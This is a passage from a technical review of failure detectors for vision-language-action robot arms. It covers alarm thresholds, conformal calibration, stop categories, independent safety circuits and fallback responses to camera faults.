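| π0.5, real robot picking up cubes | 0.572 | 0.718 |

Most of these tests used tasks that the detector had trained on. On three new tasks with OpenVLA, ReAP scored 0.568 and SAFE-MLP scored 0.537, both close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

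The reported gain over SAFE also depends on who ran the comparison. On familiar LIBERO-10 tasks with OpenVLA, Park and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 82 percent for SAFE-MLP, while Liu and colleagues measured 69 percent. The two groups used different training runs, thresholds and labels. Liu and colleagues did not test Hide-and-Seek, so these results can't show which of the two newer methods is better.

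ReAP's speed is promising for a camera monitor. The image detector takes 9.7 milliseconds and runs independently of the policy, so it could score every frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera. The predictor adds about 14 milliseconds to a policy run and could block a bad chunk before the arm moves. However, in the real-robot tests the software only recorded alarms and never stopped the robot.

Bad camera input could make the prediction itself unreliable. If the image is frozen, the predictor starts from an old view of the scene and may predict that a movement is safe when it is dangerous from the arm's actual position.

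### Using outcome data in a safety monitor

Failed runs take a lot of work to collect, and they become rarer as policies improve. In Park and colleagues' LIBERO-10 runs, π0 succeeded 84 percent of the time. At that rate, collecting 30 failures for one task, as *SAFE* did, would take about 190 attempts.

Covering or freezing a camera on purpose would produce failures faster, but it is risky on a real arm, given the forces that a frozen wrist camera led to in simulation. Simulated failures are safer to collect, but *SAFE* does not establish whether a detector trained in simulation works on a real robot.

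Deliberate faults make labeling easier because the engineer knows exactly when the camera failed. For a monitor that has to stop the arm, it makes sense to label every moment after the failure as dangerous, even if the robot still moves normally. For example, it moves normally for about a second after the wrist camera freezes.

The usual labels also record whether the robot completed its task rather than whether it acted safely. The *VLA-Scope* detector missed one run that failed because the robot barely moved for more than 100 commands, which wastes time but probably harms nobody. A detector trained on task outcomes would also learn to treat a successful run as safe even if it involved unwanted contact, as two of the WidowX blackout trials did. A safety monitor should instead learn from records of contact, force and excessive speed, which a simulator can provide for every moment of a run.

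Even with better labels, evidence from the robot's actions comes late. The risk score in *VLA-Scope* needs at least ten commands, and successive plans can't be compared until the policy runs again after the fault.

The published tests of these five detectors also did not include a camera that went black or froze during a run. Until such tests exist, the detectors are best used to detect stalled or failing tasks and alert an operator.

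## Setting the alarm threshold

A detector that does well in tests can still stop a robot dozens of times a day when the camera input is fine. The number of false stops depends on the threshold and on how rare bad input is where the robot works.

### False alarms when bad input is rare

The input check in *VLA-Scope* detected 84.6 percent of altered inputs and raised false alarms on 6.2 percent of ordinary ones. Nearly three quarters of the test inputs were altered, so about 97 percent of its alarms were correct. A working robot should meet bad input much less often. Suppose 2 percent of rollouts have it. In 1,000 rollouts:

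- 20 have bad input, and the check catches about 17 of them.
- 980 have good input, and the check raises a false alarm on about 61 of them.

Only 17 of the 78 alarms, or about 22 percent, are real. In general, if a share b of rollouts has bad input:

share of alarms that are real = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If the true-positive rate stayed the same, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 6.2 to 1.7 percent for half of the alarms to be real, and to 0.2 percent for nine in ten to be real.

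Some alarms raised by altered input are also unnecessary, because the policy often succeeds despite the alteration. In the *VLA-Scope* tests, about half of the altered inputs that the check detected led to failed runs. At that rate, only about 9 of the 78 alarms would come before a failure caused by bad input.

### Confirming an alarm over several frames

Image checks run much more often than once per rollout. At 20 frames per second, a monitor scores 576,000 frames in an eight-hour shift. If it wrongly rejects 0.1 percent of them, it raises 576 false alarms, more than one a minute.

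The usual remedy is to require three bad frames in a row before stopping. If errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, and the robot would stop needlessly about once in 1,700 shifts. At this frame rate, waiting for two more frames adds 100 milliseconds, during which a gripper moving at 0.5 meters per second travels 5 centimeters.

Errors aren't independent, though. Suppose that after one false reading the next frame also gives one 80 percent of the time, because the wrist camera is still facing the same white wall. The 576 false readings then come in about 115 groups, and 64 percent of the groups last at least three frames, so the robot still stops about 74 times per shift. To cut this to one, the monitor would have to wait for 22 more frames after the first, which takes 1.1 seconds, and the robot would travel 55 centimeters in that time.

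Confirmation is therefore a good remedy for brief glitches, such as a single corrupted frame, but a white wall needs a better check.

Detectors that run with the policy can add up scores over a window of recent policy runs. Römer and colleagues found that this greatly reduced false alarms compared with judging each policy run separately, and delayed detection by only a small share of the episode. Adding up scores from the whole rollout made detection much slower.

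### Weighing a missed hazard against a needless stop

Let C be the cost of a stop, H the harm that the stop avoids if the hazard is real, and p the probability that it is real. Stopping is worthwhile when:

p × H > C, or p > C / H

H includes only the harm that the stop can still prevent. If the alarm comes too late to avoid a collision, H may be close to zero even if the collision is severe.

Suppose a caged robot arm loses 2 minutes of work each time it stops (C), while a collision breaks a part and takes 80 minutes to clear up (H). H is 40 times C, so the arm should stop when the chance of a collision is above 2.5 percent. Up to 39 needless stops are then worth accepting to prevent one collision.

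Suppose a company would accept up to 20,000 such stops, or about 670 hours of lost work, to avoid one injury from an arm that works beside people. The arm should then stop when the chance of an injury is above 1 in 20,000, or 0.005 percent.

These limits lead to different thresholds for the same detector. Suppose that bad input causes a collision half the time in the cage, and an injury once in 100 times beside people. The table compares the *VLA-Scope* rates with an invented lower threshold, again for 1,000 rollouts of which 20 have bad input:

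| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 84.6% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 6.2% | 30% |
| Total stops | 78 | 313 |
| Net benefit in the cage, in units of one stop | 261 | 67 |
| Net benefit beside people, in units of one stop | 3,306 | 3,487 |

The lower threshold causes 235 extra stops, only about 2 of which catch bad input. The extra stops are worthwhile when the robot works beside people, but not when it works in the cage.

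Even with the lower threshold, the arm beside people would injure someone about once in 100,000 rollouts. If each rollout takes 30 seconds, that is about once in 100 eight-hour shifts. Slowing the arm or adding a separate laser scanner would reduce harm more than any choice of threshold. Seligmann and colleagues warn that robots working around people can't rely on failure predictions alone for safety.

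This calculation needs real probabilities, which are hard to get. A risk score of 0.1 from a neural network doesn't necessarily mean a 10 percent chance of harm. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of an injury per rollout is below 0.005 percent, a company would need about 60,000 rollouts without an injury.

### Separate limits for slowing, stopping and clearing

Slowing down costs less than stopping, so it should have a lower threshold. For the caged arm, suppose slowing down costs a tenth as much as a stop and avoids 60 percent of the harm. Slowing down is then worthwhile when p is above 0.1 / (0.6 × 40), or 0.4 percent. Stopping instead costs another 0.9 of a stop and avoids the remaining 40 percent of the harm, so it is worthwhile when p is above 0.9 / (0.4 × 40), or 5.6 percent. This second threshold is higher than the earlier limit of 2.5 percent because slowing down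 already avoids much of the harm.

Slowing the arm early can also make up for the time that confirmation takes. The gripper example uses a faster camera, at 30 frames per second, so waiting for two more bad frames takes 67 of the 150 milliseconds between the last good image and the start of braking. If the arm instead starts braking after the first bad frame, and speeds up again if the next is clear, braking starts after 83 milliseconds. This shortens the stopping distance at 0.5 meters per second from 0.125 to 0.092 meters, but the arm slows briefly after each false reading.

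The limit for ending an alarm should be lower than the limit for starting it. If both are 0.80 and the score goes 0.81, 0.79, 0.82, 0.78, the arm slows down and speeds up twice within four frames. If the alarm ends only after the score has stayed below 0.60 for one second, the arm slows down only once.

### Conformal prediction with 99 successful rollouts

When nobody can estimate the chance of harm, a designer can limit false alarms instead. Robot researchers usually do this with conformal prediction, which needs only successful rollouts:

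1. Record 99 successful rollouts that played no part in training the detector.
2. Write down the highest score in each.
3. Rank the 99 scores and use the fifth highest as the threshold.

Suppose the robot succeeds again under the same conditions. The new rollout's highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, so the chance that the rollout triggers any false alarm is 5 percent.

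For n calibration rollouts and a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest calibration score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This works for any detector and any distribution of scores, as long as the calibration and new rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

This method can't set a threshold with too few rollouts. A false-alarm limit of 5 percent needs at least 19 rollouts, and a limit of 1 percent needs at least 99. *ConfGuard* (2026), which monitors industrial equipment for maintenance, excludes one dataset from its guarantee because it has only two of the 19 calibration runs needed.

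A 5 percent limit still allows many false alarms. If each rollout takes 30 seconds, a robot completes 960 in an eight-hour shift, and 5 percent of those is 48 false alarms. Limiting false alarms to one per shift would take about 960 calibration rollouts.

Some robot monitors don't adjust the threshold for small samples. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the plain percentile of its calibration scores and calls the resulting false-alarm level approximate. With 20 rollouts, a threshold at the 19th-lowest score gives a false-alarm rate of 9.5 percent, while the adjusted rule uses the 20th and gives 4.8 percent.

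The 5 percent is also an average over the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 99 rollouts, about one set in 20 gives a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 9 percent. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen confidence. For 95 percent confidence with 99 rollouts, the threshold becomes the second-highest score instead of the fifth-highest. At that confidence, a 5 percent limit requires at least 59 rollouts.

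### Constant and time-varying thresholds

The method above gives one threshold for the whole rollout. But many scores normally rise at certain moments, such as during a grasp, and a threshold high enough for those moments can miss trouble at others. *Foresight* (2026) therefore lets the threshold change at each time step t:

threshold at t = μ_t + q × σ_t

Here μ_t is the average score of the calibration rollouts at step t, and σ_t measures how much those scores vary. To find q, the designer calculates (score − μ_t)/σ_t at every step of each calibration rollout, takes the largest value from each rollout, and ranks these values as before.

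Suppose q is 2.5. If the average score is 0.2 and σ_t is 0.05 early in the reach, the threshold there is 0.325. If the average is 0.5 and σ_t is 0.1 during the grasp, the threshold is 0.75. A score of 0.4 early in the reach would then raise an alarm, but it would not if the threshold were 0.75 throughout.

The average curve and q should come from different rollouts, because each rollout used in the average pulls the curve toward itself and so looks more normal than a new rollout would. Park and colleagues calculate the average from one group of calibration rollouts and rank a different group to set q.

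A time-varying threshold works only if the robot reaches each stage of the task at about the usual time. If the robot takes 3 seconds longer than usual to reach a cup, the monitor applies the threshold for a later stage to the start of the grasp. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because changed conditions can alter the robot's speed. Seligmann and colleagues also use a constant threshold, because their episodes vary greatly in length.

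Liu and colleagues also try thresholds that vary with the task's stage or the share completed. A robot can't measure exactly how much of the task remains, but it can detect whether its gripper is holding something. For a wrist camera, separate thresholds before and after the grasp are a sensible compromise, because the held object changes the view.

### Missed hazards and changed conditions

Conformal prediction does not limit how many hazards a monitor misses. A monitor that produced random numbers could be calibrated the same way to raise false alarms in 5 percent of successful rollouts, but it would catch only about 5 percent of failures. Römer and colleagues point out that a limit on missed failures would require examples of failure.

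The limit on false alarms also depends on conditions staying the same, because Agia derives it for new successful rollouts from the same conditions as the calibration rollouts. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which covers monitoring a two-armed robot, warns that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in how operators work can invalidate the limit.

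This happened in Römer and colleagues' tests of FIPER. They set false-alarm limits between 1 and 10 percent, averaging 5.5 percent, but measured false alarms in 13 to 16 percent of successful runs with the two types of threshold that the guarantee covers. The tests included changed scenes, and they had trained and calibrated the detector on the same rollouts, which the guarantee doesn't strictly allow.

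### Thresholds that adjust themselves

One response to changing conditions is to let the threshold adjust itself while the robot works. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyzes a common rule for doing this:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (e − α)

Here e is 1 if the latest score raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, α is the intended alarm rate, and η sets how quickly the threshold moves. Each alarm raises the threshold slightly, and each frame without an alarm lowers it by much less. In the long run the alarm rate stays close to α, even if the camera has a lasting fault.

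If a fault raises every score by a fixed amount δ, the rule produces about δ/η extra alarms in total, then returns to its normal alarm rate even though the fault remains. With η at 0.05, a fault that raises every score by 1 causes about 20 extra alarms.

Slow faults are even harder to notice. Suppose a camera runs at 30 frames per second, and grease on its lens raises the score by 1 over ten eight-hour shifts. This adds about 2 alarms per shift. If α is 0.1 percent, the monitor already raises 864 alarms per shift, so nobody would notice the increase.

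With a lower η, a fault triggers more alarms, but the threshold also adapts more slowly to harmless changes. It is safer to set a fixed upper limit on the threshold that automatic adjustment can't exceed, and to recalibrate only after someone has cleaned and checked the camera.

### SAFECAST: calibrating on altered runs

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare the detector for changed conditions in advance. They started with the detector from *SAFE*, which estimates risk from the policy's internal activations, and added runs with altered scenes or reworded instructions. In simulation, they put extra objects on the table. On a real robot, they also used cluttered backgrounds, new objects and different layouts. They reran the policy under each alteration, so its actions and results could change.

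The study compared four versions: *SAFE* with no altered runs, one with altered runs only in training, one with altered runs only in calibration, and SAFECAST, which uses them in both. The simulated tests used 2,406 LIBERO-Plus runs for each policy. π0 succeeded in 64 percent of its runs and OpenVLA in 29 percent.

The tests on a real robot used a Franka arm set up as in DROID, a large dataset of robot demonstrations. π0 never succeeded there until the researchers trained it on 20 more demonstrations, while π0-FAST needed no extra training. The tests included new objects and tasks, clutter, and different lighting and starting positions.

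The ROC-AUC values that Rajaprakash and colleagues report aren't comparable with ordinary ones. An ordinary ROC curve extends from no alarms to an alarm in every run. Rajaprakash and colleagues calculate thresholds for values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and count only the area under the part of the curve that those thresholds reach. A detector that always predicts failure therefore scores 0 instead of the usual 0.5.

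For example, suppose the false-positive rate runs from 5 to 60 percent over those thresholds, and the detector catches 70 percent of failures throughout. The counted area is 0.55 × 0.7, or 0.385. If straight lines completed the curve at both ends, the ordinary ROC-AUC would be about 0.74. These are the limited areas they report:

| Version | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, real robot | π0-FAST, real robot |
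|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | 0.327 | 0.594 | 0.263 | 0.550 |
| Altered runs in training | 0.428 | 0.651 | 0.265 | 0.662 |
| Altered runs in calibration | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.342 | 0.658 |
| Both (SAFECAST) | 0.447 | 0.801 | 0.381 | 0.666 |

SAFECAST has the largest area in every column, but the limited area can grow without the detector getting better at telling failed runs from successful ones. Including altered runs in calibration raised the area for the real π0 from 0.263 to 0.342, even though this changes only the thresholds and not the risk scores. Part of the gain probably comes from thresholds that cover more of the curve.

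The largest gain, for OpenVLA, was also not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making 12 comparisons. These tests compared 30 random seeds, so even the significant gains are weak evidence of how results would vary with a new set of robot runs.

The researchers also report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. For the real π0, SAFECAST raised the average F1 from 0.41 to 0.54. Always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because about 58 percent of the runs failed. None of the four versions reached 0.73 at any value of α, and SAFECAST scored only 0.24 at an α of 0.05. Scores were higher for the real π0-FAST, with 0.81 for SAFECAST, 0.75 for *SAFE* and 0.77 for always predicting failure.

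A shortage of data may explain part of the poor result. For the real π0, only 14 ordinary and 9 altered successful runs were available for calibration. Fourteen are too few for a 5 percent limit, which needs at least 19.

Simulation helped with this shortage. In a separate comparison on real π0 runs, a detector trained in simulation and calibrated on altered real runs had an F1 of 0.52 and a limited area of 0.41. A detector trained and calibrated only on real runs scored 0.48 and 0.23.

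The detector generally did worse when the altered runs included different lighting, tabletop colors and sentence structures than when they included only extra objects and simple rewording. The researchers note that SAFECAST doesn't restore the conformal guarantee, and that its performance may still drop under changes the altered runs didn't include.

A camera monitor can use the same approach for harmless changes. Its calibration set should include successful runs recorded at night, runs with the usual clutter, and runs where the wrist camera is close to a bare table. It should not include a run with a camera fault just because the run succeeded. The real WidowX arm succeeded in nine of ten trials with its scene camera black, and adding those successful runs would raise the threshold enough for the monitor to accept black frames.

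### Combining several checks

A camera monitor usually has several checks. With an OR rule, any one of them can raise the alarm, so the combined false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the separate rates. With an AND rule, the alarm goes off only if every check detects a problem, so the combined rate can't exceed the lowest separate one, but the monitor misses any hazard that even one check misses.

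Römer and colleagues tested both rules on FIPER's two scores, for unfamiliar input and for uncertain actions. With constant conformal thresholds, the results were:

| Rule | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Detection time, as a share of the longest allowed episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| OR | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

They prefer AND for general use but suggest OR where a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment. In all four of Liu and colleagues' simulated settings, ReAP's OR rule raised alarms earlier and scored better on a combined measure of accuracy and speed than either current or predicted risk alone.

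False alarms from separate checks add up in practice. On Seligmann and colleagues' drawer task with π0.5, the consistency score raised false alarms in 25 percent of successful runs and the distance score in 12 percent. When either score could trigger the alarm, the rate was 33 percent, although each threshold was set to allow at most 5 percent. To keep the total within 5 percent, a designer has to split that 5 percent between the checks. Two checks at 2.5 percent each need at least 39 calibration rollouts, compared with 19 for a check at 5 percent.

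Checks for different faults should be combined with OR, so that any one of them can raise the alarm. Requiring both a frame counter and a darkness check to fire would miss a frozen image that is bright or a black image that is up to date. AND makes more sense for two measurements of the same fault that give false alarms for different reasons. For example, a bare table can cause low contrast and a lamp can cause a sudden change in brightness, but a covered lens usually causes both.

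### Operators who stop trusting the alarm

Frequent false alarms can cancel much of the benefit of good detection if a person decides whether to act on each alarm. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave people a task with alarms that were real 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real.

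An operator who did the same in this section's first example would act on about 22 percent of alarms. The monitor detects 84.6 percent of bad inputs, but the operator would respond to only about 18 percent of all bad inputs. A stop that protects people should therefore be automatic.

People can still turn off an automatic system if it gives too many false alarms. In 1997, a Korean Air jet crashed into a hill while approaching Guam, killing 228 people. The Federal Aviation Administration had deliberately restricted the airport's low-altitude warning system because it produced too many nuisance alarms, and the US National Transportation Safety Board named this as a contributing factor.

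Frequent false alarms don't always lead people to ignore real ones. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 collision alerts from US air traffic control. About 45 percent were false, but they found no evidence that controllers at centers with more false alerts ignored real ones or responded to them more slowly. Controllers were already watching the aircraft and often acted before the alert came. An operator who supervises several robots and looks up only when an alarm sounds is more likely to start ignoring alarms.

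## Choosing what the robot does after an alarm

An alarm only helps if the robot's response is safer than carrying on. For an arm with an empty gripper, stopping is nearly always safer. But an arm carrying a pan of hot oil can spill it by stopping abruptly, and a drone falls if it cuts its motors. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which sets out a framework for robot safety, therefore treats the safest available state as dependent on the robot and its task.

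### From slowing down to calling a person

A designer can choose from seven main responses. The times here are for the gripper example, with the arm moving at 0.5 meters per second and braking at 2.5 meters per second squared. They are measured from when the command reaches the drives.

| Response | What it needs | Time | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A speed limit that the policy can't override | 0.16 s to reach 0.1 m/s | Black or frozen camera |
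| Shorten the action chunk | Fresh, usable images | Up to 0.5 s, until the current chunk ends | Any lasting camera fault |
| Hold position with the power on | Joint readings and working drives | 0.2 s | Arm pressing on a person, vehicle in a live lane |
| Withdraw along the path just travelled | A record of recent arm positions | 0.2 s to stop, then 1 s per 10 cm at 0.1 m/s | Someone behind the arm, gripper holding a fixed object |
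| Controlled stop, then power off | Working drives, and brakes that hold the arm | 0.2 s, then the power goes off | Drone, legged robot, load in a gripper that needs power |
| Immediate power cut | Mechanical brakes | Depends on the brakes | As above, and the arm may leave its path |
| Handover | A person who is free and can see the scene | Seconds to tens of seconds | Robot still moving while it waits |

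The robot should choose among these responses according to the fault, not try them from top to bottom. Slowing down suits faults that leave a usable image, such as mild blur. At 0.1 meters per second, the gripper's stopping distance falls from 12.5 to 1.7 centimeters. If the camera freezes, no speed is safe for long, so the arm should stop at once.

A shorter chunk gives the policy newer images, which helps when the scene is changing quickly but does nothing for a covered lens.

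*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) has the robot make a safe stop when no proposed action is acceptable. If that isn't enough, the robot backs up a short distance, then replans, then calls a human. Stopping comes first because engineers can verify the braking in advance for every state in which the robot is supposed to work. The framework also records how often the robot reaches each response, because a robot that stays safe only by repeatedly stopping isn't useful.

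### Withdrawing along the path just travelled

In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) tested withdrawal as a way to recover from mistakes. Their software, Backtrack, uses the policy's internal features to estimate the chance of failure. If the estimate passes a threshold between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on the policy, the software pauses the policy, reverses the arm's recent movements and then lets the policy try again.

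It reverses the movements the arm actually made, which can differ from the commands. Suppose the policy commands the arm to move down 2 centimeters, but the table blocks it. Reversing the command would raise the arm 2 centimeters above where it started.

On LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated tasks, Backtrack raised the success rate by 7.4 percentage points for the policy SmolVLA, 7.1 for π0-FAST and 1.6 for π0.5. These gains were in addition to the 2.3 to 3.7 points from doubling the time limit alone.

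Withdrawing can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. If a policy succeeds in a share S of runs and fails in a share F, and withdrawal rescues a fraction c of the failures but ruins a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by:

cF − bS

On one group of tasks, π0.5 already succeeded 99.2 percent of the time. Turning 1 percent of those successes into failures would lower the success rate more than fixing every failure would raise it.

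Withdrawal is attractive after a camera fault because it needs only joint readings, but Landeg and Tambe tested it with working cameras. One version of Backtrack uses the policy's view of the scene to decide how far to go back, so withdrawing a short, fixed distance is safer after a camera fault.

Backtrack also reverses gripper commands, so if the arm withdraws past the point where it grasped an object, the gripper releases it. A safety response should normally keep the gripper closed. The arm should also stop first, then withdraw slowly and only if another sensor shows that the path is clear, because someone may have reached into the space behind it. ActFovea, the monitor that compares images with joint motion, allows at most one small backward movement.

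### When standing still is dangerous

When a robot arm carrying a pan of hot liquid slows at a constant rate a, the liquid's surface settles at a slope of a/g, where g is gravitational acceleration. At 2.5 meters per second squared, the slope is about 0.25, so in a pan 24 centimeters wide the liquid rises about 3 centimeters at the front edge. Sloshing can carry it higher. Braking at 0.5 meters per second squared reduces the rise to 0.6 centimeters but lengthens the stopping distance from 0.125 to 0.325 meters. To stop within the original distance at this gentler rate, the arm could carry the pan no faster than 0.29 meters per second.

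After the arm stops, it is still holding the pan. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes setting down a carried mug as a possible fallback if there is a suitable surface and the robot can feasibly reach it. An arm whose camera image is black would need the position of a suitable surface, such as a fixed tray, stored beforehand.

If the arm has pinned a person, holding its position keeps pressing on them, and cutting the power locks the brakes with the person still trapped. The arm needs to detect the contact through its joint forces and then yield or back off gently. People nearby also need a way to release the brakes by hand, and they have to know how to use it.

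A drone has to hover, fly away or land while measuring its movement without the failed camera. A legged robot should lower itself to a stable position before its power goes off. Its balance controller has to keep working until then, so cutting power immediately is suitable only if a fall is less dangerous than continued movement.

A vehicle that stops in a live lane risks being hit from behind. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the road shoulder as an example of a "minimal risk condition", a safe place to end a journey that the vehicle can't finish. The vehicle has to stay within its safety limits all the way there, which requires enough working sensors to change lanes.

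### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop:

| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | Off |
| 1 | The drives bring the machine to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The drives bring the machine to a controlled stop | On |

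The stop category affects the arm's path as well as its power. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm can leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on that path. The difference matters when the arm is reaching into a narrow space.

Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* warns that category 0 stops can wear out the joint brakes and advises using them only when unavoidable. A category 1 stop also leaves the robot without power, but not always immediately. ABB's *Product manual* for the IRC5 controller gives a delay of about one second before the drives lose power.

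Category 2 lets the robot restart fastest, but manufacturers differ on when to use it. wenglor's *Stop Category* rules it out for emergency stops. Rainbow Robotics includes a version called SS2 among its safety functions. SS2 is meant to keep checking that the robot is standing still.

For an ordinary arm, a category 2 stop is a reasonable first response to a camera fault that may be brief, as long as a separate safety function checks that the arm isn't moving. If the fault continues, the robot can switch to a category 1 stop. A category 0 stop is for when the drives or their controller can't be trusted to stop the arm. Universal Robots uses it when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the system detects a fault.

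### Keeping an independent stop circuit

A camera monitor usually runs on the same computer as the policy and uses the same images. If the computer hangs, the policy and the monitor can both stop working. *Physical AI* warns that shared failures in sensing, models or timing can make both the normal action and the fallback unsafe.

People near the robot therefore need protection that works without the camera or any neural network. *Safety manual for robot*, also for ABB controllers, describes connecting a safety-rated presence sensor directly to a safety input on the robot controller. When the sensor detects someone, the controller starts a protective stop, regardless of what the policy commands.

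Universal Robots says the testing company TÜV Rheinland has certified all its robots' safety functions to "PLd Category 3". Category 3, which is unrelated to the stop categories, means that a single fault doesn't disable the safety function. Performance level d (PLd) allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

Testing alone could not realistically show that a learned monitor meets this limit. Showing it with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years on one robot. The monitor would have to meet the limit for missed faults as well as broken hardware, and the input check in *VLA-Scope* missed about 15 percent of altered inputs.

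The learned monitor is still useful because a laser scanner can't detect that a camera has frozen or that the robot is about to knock over a glass. The monitor should only be able to make the robot more cautious. Universal Robots arms, for example, have a safety input that selects a reduced mode with stricter limits. A monitor could request that mode when the camera image gets worse, and the certified controller would then enforce the limits even if the policy commanded a faster movement. The monitor should not be able to cancel a stop that the scanner triggered. If the monitor's signal disappears, the robot should treat that as an alarm.

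Some automated vehicles also have a backup for perception. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) adds a second perception system that doesn't use AI, for the vehicle to fall back on when its neural networks process an unfamiliar scene.

### Repairing the image instead of stopping

A robot that stops for every camera fault finishes fewer tasks, so an alternative is to repair the input and continue. Suh and colleagues tried two repairs and measured their effect on the arm's surroundings.

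The first needs no retraining. For each camera, the researchers averaged the embeddings of normal images, position by position. When an image was completely black or an exact copy of the previous one, the software replaced its embedding with this average. The policy then received something like a typical view instead of a black or outdated one. These are the results for π0.5 with proprioception, as percentages of 150 simulated episodes:

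| Fault | Success without repair | Success with repair | Change in episodes with other objects disturbed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera black from the start | 22.7 | 64.7 | +6.7 |
| Scene camera frozen from the start | 6.0 | 68.0 | −15.3 |
| Wrist camera black from the start | 23.3 | 24.0 | +2.0 |
| Wrist camera frozen from the start | 0 | 26.0 | −16.0 |
| Wrist camera black from the grasp | 76.7 | 50.7 | +0.7 |
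| Wrist camera frozen from the grasp | 68.7 | 47.3 | 0 |

When the scene camera went black, the repair nearly tripled success but doubled the share of episodes with disturbed objects, from 6.7 to 13.3 percent. Suh and colleagues suggest that a black image makes the policy move less, while the repair's average embedding makes it act as if it had a valid view. The repair reduced disturbance when the camera froze, perhaps because it removed false information. Although the repair usually helped, it lowered success when the wrist camera failed at the grasp.

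None of these tests compared the repair with stopping, but their results allow a rough comparison. With the scene camera black, the repaired policy completed 97 of 150 episodes and disturbed other objects in 20. An arm that stopped immediately would complete none and probably disturb almost nothing, so stopping would lose about five completed tasks for each episode of disturbance it prevented. That makes stopping a poor choice for an arm sorting soft toys in a cage, but a good one for an arm working among glassware or next to a person. The count of 20 may also be too low, because the researchers measured disturbance only over the first five seconds or so.

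The second repair was to black out one camera's image in 20 percent of training samples. For π0.5 with proprioception, training on scene-camera blackouts raised the success rate with a frozen scene camera from 2.7 to 53.0 percent, even though the training included no frozen images. The share of episodes with disturbed objects fell from 25.3 to 6.0 percent.

Without proprioception, the results for a frozen wrist camera were mixed. After training on wrist-camera blackouts, the robot exceeded a joint speed limit in 0.39 percent of steps, down from 2.93 percent. But its arm was touching something it shouldn't in 9.98 percent of steps, up from 5.91 percent, and it never completed the task.

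Blackout training is useful because it can make the policy behave better before the arm stops, but it is weak evidence that the arm can safely continue. The average embedding needs testing with each policy, since it reduced GR00T's success under a scene blackout. Even with the gated repair in *LIBERO-MAX*, which fixes noise and black patches, success remained well below normal.

*ForkCast* (2026) chooses between continuing and several repairs, such as moving the camera for a better view or correcting the arm's motion. It chooses only after one action chunk ends and before the next begins, so the robot still needs a faster way to stop. Such repairs are useful for finishing a short, necessary movement, such as setting down a hot pan, before the robot stops.

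### Planning the escape before the alarm

A robot that starts looking for a safe place only after the alarm may find that it can no longer reach one. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, avoid this by planning the fallback all the time. Their method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which the robot plans a short stretch of movement, carries out the first step and then plans again. At each step, the robot does the following:

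1. It makes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same movement.
2. It checks that the fallback ends in a "recovery set", a group of states where the robot can stay safe without its vision system. The fallback can use only the measurements that still work after the fault.
3. It carries out the shared first movement.
4. If an alarm comes, it follows the rest of the fallback plan. Otherwise, it returns to the first step.

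In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it couldn't land safely. It kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only once it could reach one on the far side. A drone that looked for a landing place only after its vision failed came down on the road.

The method also depends on the monitor noticing the fault in time. The researchers calibrate the monitor on runs with known vision faults, which lets them limit missed faults, whereas the conformal thresholds in the previous section limited false alarms. For a limit of 5 percent, they need at least 20 such runs from the same conditions in which the robot will work.

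They tested this on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. Its vision network had been trained only on images from clear mornings, and the test added rain, snow and darkness. After 100 calibration runs, they set the risk limit at 10 percent, and the aircraft stayed on the runway throughout the test. In more than 80 percent of the runs where the fallback stopped the aircraft, it would otherwise have failed.

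A robot arm can use a much simpler version. Its recovery set consists of states in which the arm is still and its load is stable, and it can reach them using only joint readings. The speed limit calculated from the last good image ensures that the arm can stop within the clear space ahead, as long as nobody approaches faster than the calculation assumes.

#### Fallbacks that depend on a slow model

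Choosing between several fallbacks can take longer than stopping. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that uses a fast check to detect anything unusual and a large language model to choose a response. While the language model is running, a drone using AESOP follows a path that keeps every fallback within reach, which usually means slowing down.

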